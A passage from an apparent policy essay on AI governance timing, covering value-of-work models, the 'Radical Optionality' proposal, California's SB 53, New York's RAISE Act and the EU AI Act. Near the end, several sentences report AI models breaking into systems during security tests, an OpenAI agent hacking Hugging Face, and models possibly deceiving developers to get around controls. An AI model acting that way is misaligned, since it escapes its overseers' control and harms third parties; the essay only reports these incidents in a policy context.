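- n is how relevant present work is to early AI, divided by how relevant it is to late AI
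- r is the total work that late AI will eventually receive divided by the total for early AI

The last term reflects diminishing returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra hour therefore raises the chance of a solution about ten times as much for a problem that will receive 1,000 hours as for one that will receive 10,000.

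Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the respondents thought early AI much less likely.

His second model assumes that research attracts more research, so a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far makes the total 1 per cent larger from then on. The comparison then depends on p and on how much work each problem has already received. The colleagues' median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models.

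The inputs came from five to eight people and varied widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. Under these models, a low probability of early AI does not justify ignoring it. If the two periods were equally likely and the other median estimates stayed the same, the models would favour work on early AI by factors of 15 and 3.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* applies similar reasoning to charitable money and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation as an important funder. The foundation collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, which shows one danger of saving resources for later.

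### Work that extra staff cannot speed up

Some work consists of steps that people must finish in order. Ord's example is a skyscraper, whose builders cannot start a storey until they have finished the structure below it.

Suppose a country wants a system for inspecting AI companies. It has to pass a law, run a trial, correct the faults and then negotiate inspections abroad, which takes four years in total. It also needs 20 staff-years of other work, such as writing manuals, which any number of people can share. If the shared work comes after the other steps:

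time in years = 4 + 20 ÷ number of staff

The system takes eight years with five staff, five years with 20, and slightly more than four years with 2,000, or with AI doing the work of 2,000. If the country expects AGI in three years, it can't hire enough people to be ready. It could have been ready just in time if it had started two years earlier with 20 staff.

AI might shorten some of the four years, perhaps by drafting the law or simulating part of the trial, but official schedules can be harder to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly in part because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

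Ord was less certain about this reason for starting early than about the others. The business examples he knew of suggested that it mattered over a couple of years at most. Treaties and public institutions can take longer, but the argument still supports starting years ahead more clearly than starting decades ahead.

Organisations will also need time to put AI's help to use. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much AI might speed up safety and security work. On quite optimistic assumptions, the work might go three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, which would fit 13 years of work into two, a gain of 11 years. Greenblatt thought delays and other difficulties might halve that gain to about six years.

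### How much to rely on future help

*Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy, would leave more for later than MacAskill and Moorhouse would. It argues that there are too few people to work on all the open questions, and that AI will eventually make extra research done today far less valuable, unless that research is useful before then. It roughly guesses that the capacity for such research will grow 100-fold in about five years, though this could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

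The essay argues for postponing most work on space governance unless someone can show a reason for urgency. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the coming negotiations are such a reason. Both sides could accept a short clause on space probes now and leave a detailed plan for dividing up the galaxy until later.

The case for postponing also depends on how likely AI is to help. Suppose an hour's work on a distant problem is worth 10 units if no AI help comes, but only 0.1 if AI later does a hundred times as much. The hour is then worth about 5 units on average if the chance of help is 50 per cent, and about 1 if it is 90 per cent. If an hour on a more immediate problem is worth 4, the distant problem should come second only if the chance of help is above about 61 per cent. Expected help from AI is therefore a reason to give distant problems less attention, but rarely to drop them altogether.

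Very fast progress may not happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative model in which the tasks that many researchers can share run out, and science has to wait for slow experiments. In this model, even a ten million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth only to about 20 per cent a year, slightly above the 15 per cent that counts as a tenfold acceleration. The model also leaves out the fact that new discoveries get harder to make. They concede that a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be a clear prediction. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also says that AI self-improvement might not work.

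METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, which supports the idea that AI can speed up AI research. It is weaker evidence that AI can speed up medicine or materials science, where physical experiments take longer. But slower progress would also weaken the argument for leaving problems to AI, because AI's help would come later or be less powerful, though governments would still have Collingridge's reason to wait.

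MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with the argument from asymmetry, comparing cheap preparation to home insurance, which people must buy before they see smoke. This is a good defence of training a few specialists in space law, but a poor defence of another of their suggestions, speeding up AI algorithms now so that the period of fastest change starts earlier and is more gradual. That would leave less time for every measure with a long lead time, and would do harm if the change turned out to be no more gradual.

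People who act early may also impose their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse want responsible people to hold power when superintelligence arrives, but voters and governments disagree about who is responsible. Their definition of a grand challenge also depends on a moral judgement, because a challenge qualifies only if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between painless extinction and an ideal civilisation. The organisers at Asilomar could leave out subjects that mattered to other people, and anyone setting an agenda for superintelligence has even more scope to do so.

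To limit this danger, they recommend temporary or conditional norms and AI advisers that present a range of ethical views. Companies already decide how their models answer moral questions, so waiting would not keep the choice of values open. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* also separates the questions that AI can answer well from those that people ought to answer themselves. If people ought to decide the rights of digital minds themselves, they will still need a public debate even with better AI, and that debate could take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research into which of these rights would be desirable, and under what conditions. They do not want governments to grant as many of them as possible now.

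## Building government capacity before writing rules: the radical optionality proposal

Governments can't wait for future AI to build a competent regulator, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and passing the necessary laws can take years. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that democratic governments should start this work immediately and hold off on most restrictions on AI developers until they know more. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow.

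Radical optionality, as its proponents define it, means avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They admit that keeping options open is a moderate aim. The proposal is radical because they think governments should accept spending "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on it. Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, quotes a version of the essay with the milder word "extraordinary".

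### Four assumptions

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

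Winter and Bullock leave others to defend the ten-year possibility. In a shorter article in July, Bullock (2026) asked readers to accept only that transformative AI might arrive within about 15 years. Winter and Bullock also describe two cases in which their advice would stop applying. If progress in AI stalls, most of the preparation will have been unnecessary. If transformative AI is about to arrive and serious dangers are already appearing, governments may need actual rules.

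The claim that oversight is inevitable is easy to accept because even limited oversight would make it true. Strong encryption has military uses, and the United States restricted its export for years before relaxing most of those controls around 2000. These controls were a form of oversight, but they required nothing like the institutions Winter and Bullock have in mind. The assumption therefore supports building some government capacity but doesn't show how much is needed.

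### What each policy keeps open

Winter and Bullock recommend starting with two kinds of rules that make AI companies disclose information. Transparency rules require companies to publish documents that outside researchers can check, and reporting rules require them to give more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. Audits would come later. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Such reports keep open the option of writing a well-informed rule later, because officials will already know what companies test for and how they protect their models.

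Whistleblower protection keeps open the option of acting on a danger that no law yet forbids. California law already protects most employees of the leading AI companies who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous model may not break any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. They support a bipartisan bill that would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security. US railway workers already have similar protection.

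If an agency can update a law's definitions, a government can change which models the law covers without passing a new one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to lower the threshold. The $6 million excludes research and later training, so the threshold may have been less outdated than it appears. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", the usual legal term for the most capable systems. They also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only after a specified event.

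By testing AI models itself, the government keeps the option of disagreeing with a company's assessment of its own model. The essay recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law, more money and a wider remit.

Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. A company can delay the release of a dangerous model if the weights are secure, but no government can recall weights that a foreign power has copied. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, which the United States could make a condition of federal grants and contracts.

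These options are of little use without people who can carry them out. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also want agencies and allied countries to set up secure ways of sharing information before a crisis, since they could not do so during one.

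Some of these policies are binding rules, and a company that ignored a reporting duty or punished a whistleblower would face a penalty. The proposal therefore combines building capacity with light rules meant mainly to inform the government.

### The market, precaution and prediction

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but do little else about AI. Winter and Bullock partly sympathize, since governments often regulate new technology badly, but they think his position tacitly assumes that AI will never become very powerful. Almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did, no government will leave it to the market, and an unprepared one might regulate it harshly and incompetently.

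The nuclear comparison is a good reason to prepare, but it is less useful for deciding what to regulate. A nuclear bomb has one main use, while a general-purpose AI has millions, so a government could control the military uses of AI and follow Thierer's advice on the rest.

The precautionary principle, in its strictest form, forbids anything that might be dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would stop every revolutionary technology. They object less to the European Union's version, which also counts the costs of regulating. They have more difficulty with the argument that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. They reply that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Since nobody can show whether AI's risks or benefits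 are greater, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

That rule of thumb is weak evidence about extinction, because if a past technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

Supporters of anticipatory governance want regulators to forecast dangers and write rules before harm appears. Winter and Bullock think governments forecast technology very badly and then find their rules hard to change. They acknowledge that their own plan also relies on forecasts, but only broad ones, for example that transformative AI may arrive and would have military uses.

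They also argue that people who want stricter rules should support the plan because much stronger measures, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres, cannot pass soon. The political situation has changed since April. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. These measures are milder than a ban but go well beyond gathering information.

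### Why rules stick

Mistaken rules matter in the United States because legislators can rarely correct them quickly. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a group that benefits from a law can often block a change that most people would accept. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may come to favor it, because newcomers will have to pay too. Legislators also copy one another. New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model in 2026, so two legislatures would now have to correct any flaw in it.

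Winter and Bullock's main example of a rule that aged badly is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of albums, then perfect copies of the copies. Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers had to pay royalties of 2 per cent on recorders and 3 per cent on blank media. In return, consumers gained protection from lawsuits over private copying.

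The Act, which is still in force, covers machines designed or marketed mainly for copying music. It does not cover ordinary computers, because people buy them mainly for other purposes. By the late 1990s people were copying CDs onto their hard drives and swapping compressed files online. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was also outside the Act, partly because it took its music from a computer. The copying that record companies had feared was happening largely on machines the Act did not cover.

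According to Winter and Bullock, the arrival of the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But millions of people already owned computers in 1992, and Congress deliberately excluded those machines from the Act. Its mistake was to regulate a type of machine when the concern was copying. The case therefore supports updatable definitions at least as strongly as it supports waiting. It is also more an example of an ineffective rule than of one that stopped progress, since digital music developed anyway.

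Nuclear power would be a more serious warning. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably kept it from becoming cheap, and that air pollution it could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Parson, by contrast, counts the strict control of nuclear power as a success. Construction delays, changing designs and high interest rates also made plants expensive, so it is hard to tell how much regulation added to the cost.

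Nuclear power is also a poor example of premature rules. American regulators tightened many requirements during the 1970s and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in response to experience with dozens of reactors already running. This history suggests that safety rules accumulate and seldom loosen, which is a reason to worry about late rules as well as early ones.

The National Institutes of Health loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly 30 times. It could revise them without asking Congress, and laboratories were producing evidence quickly and cheaply. A legislature could give an AI agency the same freedom to revise its rules, but it can't guarantee that the evidence will arrive as fast.

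### When a 95 per cent chance of waste is acceptable

Winter and Bullock claim that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of wasting its money, the 5 per cent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over.

A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth $2 billion. For the measure to return a thousand times its cost on average, success must be worth $2 trillion. That is less than 2 per cent of annual world output, so a measure that noticeably improved the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution could be worth that much. But "some positive impact" is a much lower standard, which a report could meet by slightly improving an official's briefing.

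The claim also omits the chance that the measure does harm. The table uses the same $100 million cost and 5 per cent chance of gaining $2 trillion, but adds a separate 5 per cent chance that the measure backfires.

| Damage if the measure backfires | Average result |
|---|---:|
| None | Gain of $99.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | Gain of $49.9 billion |
| $2 trillion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | Loss of $10.1 billion |

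Making the measure ten times as expensive would worsen each result by only $0.9 billion, which hardly matters with stakes this large. The answer depends on comparing two unlikely outcomes that nobody can measure. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to beware of counterproductive measures and to account for harm to innovation. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on those judgements, and the 95 per cent figure doesn't help anyone make them.

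Without such judgements, the argument would justify almost anything. If the outcome of the AI transition is worth $1,000 trillion, a 5 per cent chance of improving it by a tenth is worth $5 trillion. People could cite that figure to argue for a moratorium on data centres or for huge subsidies to build them. Winter and Bullock's reply to the argument from extinction applies here too, because there may be an immense possible benefit to weigh against an immense possible harm.

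Like money, people who can test the most advanced models well are in short supply. If an agency assigns them to a project with a 5 per cent chance of working, it can't use them on one with a 50 per cent chance, however large its budget.

The claim is most convincing for measures that need few scarce experts and are unlikely to do serious damage, such as faster government hiring or secure channels for sharing information. It is much less convincing for any power that officials could abuse.

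### Abuse, delay and disuse

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals only help officials become better informed. Clark supports every recommendation in the essay but is less confident about this answer. He writes in Import AI that a sufficiently motivated government can find a way to use a power much more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

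A worse possibility is that a government uses its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. A government might need those same powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that great skill at testing models would rarely help a government threaten its citizens.

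Even with more money, an agency may struggle to keep expert staff if politicians can easily replace its leaders. A reader of Bullock's July article raised this problem after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. According to the reader, the president can now remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Flexible agencies can also weaken democracy, because a regulator that changes its rules quickly gives the public less time to comment. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must balance speed against public input. They warn that an unprepared government might end up with something even less democratic, such as the crash military project to build AGI that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted.

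Some people would rather leave most oversight to private bodies. According to the essay, this has advantages, but the best-known proposals still need a capable public office to license the private regulators. A group of companies also has no legal power over a member that breaks its rules.

The plan may suit the AI industry too well. It requires little of companies now, and several have already requested or accepted parts of it. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Bullock, discusses this concern. Company support doesn't make a policy wrong, but delay creates the problem Collingridge described, since duties will be harder to impose once more people depend on the products. Winter and Bullock's strongest reply is that a better-informed regulator could write a rule with fewer mistakes, which would be easier to defend.

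That reply fails if the government never uses the capacity it has built. According to the essay, governments should act when the need for regulation "becomes clear", but Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when that is. An if-then rule would reduce the problem, but someone would have to choose the triggering event in advance, which requires some of the prediction that Winter and Bullock distrust.

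### What California and New York did

California came close to following the essay's advice before the essay was published. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts. Their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), treated early policy choices as critical because they shape later technology and law, and warned that the chance to establish effective governance might not last indefinitely. The experts concentrated on information as a way to act soon while taking care over choices with lasting effects. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting, which the state senator behind SB 1047 then built into a new bill, SB 53.

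New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely resembles SB 53. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a confidential summary of risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

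The table compares the California and New York laws. The California details come from the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York details come from an alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 |
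| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone's life is in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| How the state can update it | A state department recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides | A new office can add reporting duties, and from 2028 recommends changes to the law |

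The laws may not require companies to report some of the warning signs a regulator would most want to see. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government could steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company would not have to report an incident until someone was hurt. By then the company's own government would have lost the option that Winter and Bullock want security to preserve. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests would probably not count as critical safety incidents either, unless the models had deceived the company to get around its controls.

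Enforcement also depends on what the state can find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the delay was meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Legislators can also handle lead times as the earlier version did, by passing a requirement now and delaying its start until people are able to carry it out. Passing it early also gives auditors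 a reason to train.

New York wrote its rules before it had the staff to administer them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Rules may be easier to change before they take effect, when companies have not yet adapted to them.

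Hochul announced the new oversight office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That was almost six months after she signed the final law and little more than three before it takes effect. The office opened its registration site on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Winter and Bullock recommend the reverse order, building capacity before writing rules. The deadline may have helped the state find staff and money, but it left the office very little time to learn its job.

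Winter and Bullock doubt that individual states can handle detailed confidential reports securely. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests a partial remedy in which states would share such reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### The federal effort to override state laws

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. A bill before Congress in June 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later reduced to five, without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt them.

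Winter and Bullock think the federal government should eventually regulate frontier AI, because one set of rules would be simpler for everyone. But they object to Congress canceling state laws before it has decided what should replace them. That would remove the only rules the country has, and Congress passes so few laws that it may not supply others for years. Congress could instead cancel state transparency laws and replace them with federal ones in the same bill.

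In April, proponents of radical optionality called the danger of a burdensome patchwork of state laws almost purely hypothetical. It is somewhat less hypothetical now that California and New York have different deadlines for reporting incidents. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, that also starts in 2027. The different deadlines are a small burden, because a company can meet both by using the shorter one. Conflicting definitions or safety requirements would be harder to manage.

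In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that came closer to what the essay recommends. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It also included audits twice a year, which neither state law requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate proposal that Stan described in September would also override state laws.

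The three-year limit partly addresses the problem of rules that are hard to remove. A permanent override stays in place unless Congress acts, which it seldom does. Supporters of a temporary one have to persuade Congress to renew it by showing that it worked. SB 53 includes a different safeguard. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let companies meet the law's incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard at least as strict.

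## The European Union's AI Act: a law written while the technology changed

The European Union, like New York, wrote its AI rules before building the capacity to enforce them, but it started earlier and on a much larger scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 they amended the Act before some of its main duties took effect. The Act is therefore a good test of what happens when binding rules come early and the technology then changes.

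### Rules for uses

By 2021 European politicians had been asking for action on AI for several years. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), national leaders called in 2017 for a "sense of urgency" about emerging trends such as AI. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020, consulted widely and proposed a law in April 2021.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted particular uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban the worst uses and leave the least risky ones alone. Most of its detailed duties applied to high-risk systems, which were either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a listed use, such as choosing job applicants or grading exams.

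This approach avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma. Officials could not know how AI would develop, but they knew how employers discriminate and what happens when a medical device fails. A rule about hiring software can also continue to apply after a complete change in how the software works.

A law organised by intended use is less suitable for a system that has no particular use. The developer of exam-grading software knows what the product is for and can test it for that job. But a teacher might instead paste exam essays into a chatbot built to answer almost any question, and the law gives that chatbot's developer little idea of what to test.

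### General-purpose models join the bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. Such a model need not be an AGI, and may be far worse than a human expert at most tasks. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that the first draft did not cover these models and links their inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because the common position that member governments adopted six days after its release already contained provisions on general-purpose systems.

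The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. None of these duties depends on what counts as AGI or when it will arrive.

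### A year of duties without penalties

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but companies learned the details late. The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. On 18 July, about two weeks before the duties applied, it adopted guidelines on which models and companies were covered, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports.

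The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies by other means. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe ways to meet the legal duties. A harmonised standard, a technical specification from Europe's official standards bodies, would protect companies better, because the law presumes that anyone who follows one is complying and makes no such presumption for the Code. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

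For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the new duties. Its AI Office used the time to collect information and hold technical discussions with providers, and most of the relevant companies signed the Code, according to the Commission. Officials therefore gained some of the experience that Winter and Bullock want governments to have before they regulate, although the companies already had a legal duty to comply.

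On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks and order a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

### A line drawn in computing power

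The law presumes that a model is advanced enough for the extra duties if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

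Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out a week before the Act took effect, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

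6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. With the same training data, a model would cross the line at about 107 billion parameters.

The main advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is complete. Providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model above the threshold, so officials can hear about the model before it exists.

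Computing power, however, is only a rough guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek's base model, V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it was among the best in the world in early 2025.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^23 to train it further to solve problems step by step. The total of 9.5 × 10^24 is still below the Act's threshold, though the model may now solve problems it could not solve before. The company could then let the model work longer on each answer, or give it tools for searching the web and running code. These changes would not add to the total because they are not training.

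### The power to move the line

The drafters expected the threshold to go out of date. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the current text, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer.

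The Commission had not used this power when the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) said that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and member governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Companies preparing for August also had reason to want the rules unchanged, so the freedom to update a law quickly can conflict with the need to keep it predictable.

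Article 51 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Commission must, however, review the list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025).

Changing the threshold would not solve the whole problem. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, as in California and New York, it would exclude Llama 3.1, but also some newer and more capable models that needed less computing power. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek's V3, but it would also cover any model with more than about 32 billion parameters trained on as much data as Llama 3.1, and many of those would be unremarkable.

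For this reason, the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. This catches efficient models better, but it requires people who can recognise them, and the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

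### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It became law in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) and came into force six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

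| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

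The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would apply the rules. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

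Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission originally wanted to link the new start date to progress on the standards, with December 2027 as the latest possible date for the listed uses. The final law uses fixed dates instead of this trigger. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around but may arrive before the standards are ready.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the rules, which the original timetable would not have allowed. Most software changes often enough to limit this effect, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the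 same.

Other amendments corrected the law itself. Since February 2025, the law had required every company that supplied or used AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Lawmakers decided this was unsuitable for many firms and replaced it with a weaker duty to support training. They narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one could have classed too many products as high-risk. They moved AI in machinery to a separate law. They also added powers, including one that lets the AI Office enter a company's premises to investigate AI products built on the company's own models.

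### The first months of enforcement

The new powers over general-purpose models arrived just after AI systems had broken out of their developers' tests. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic had begun to disclose break-ins by its own models. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies.

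The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first round went to more than 30 companies, almost as many as the unit had staff, according to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

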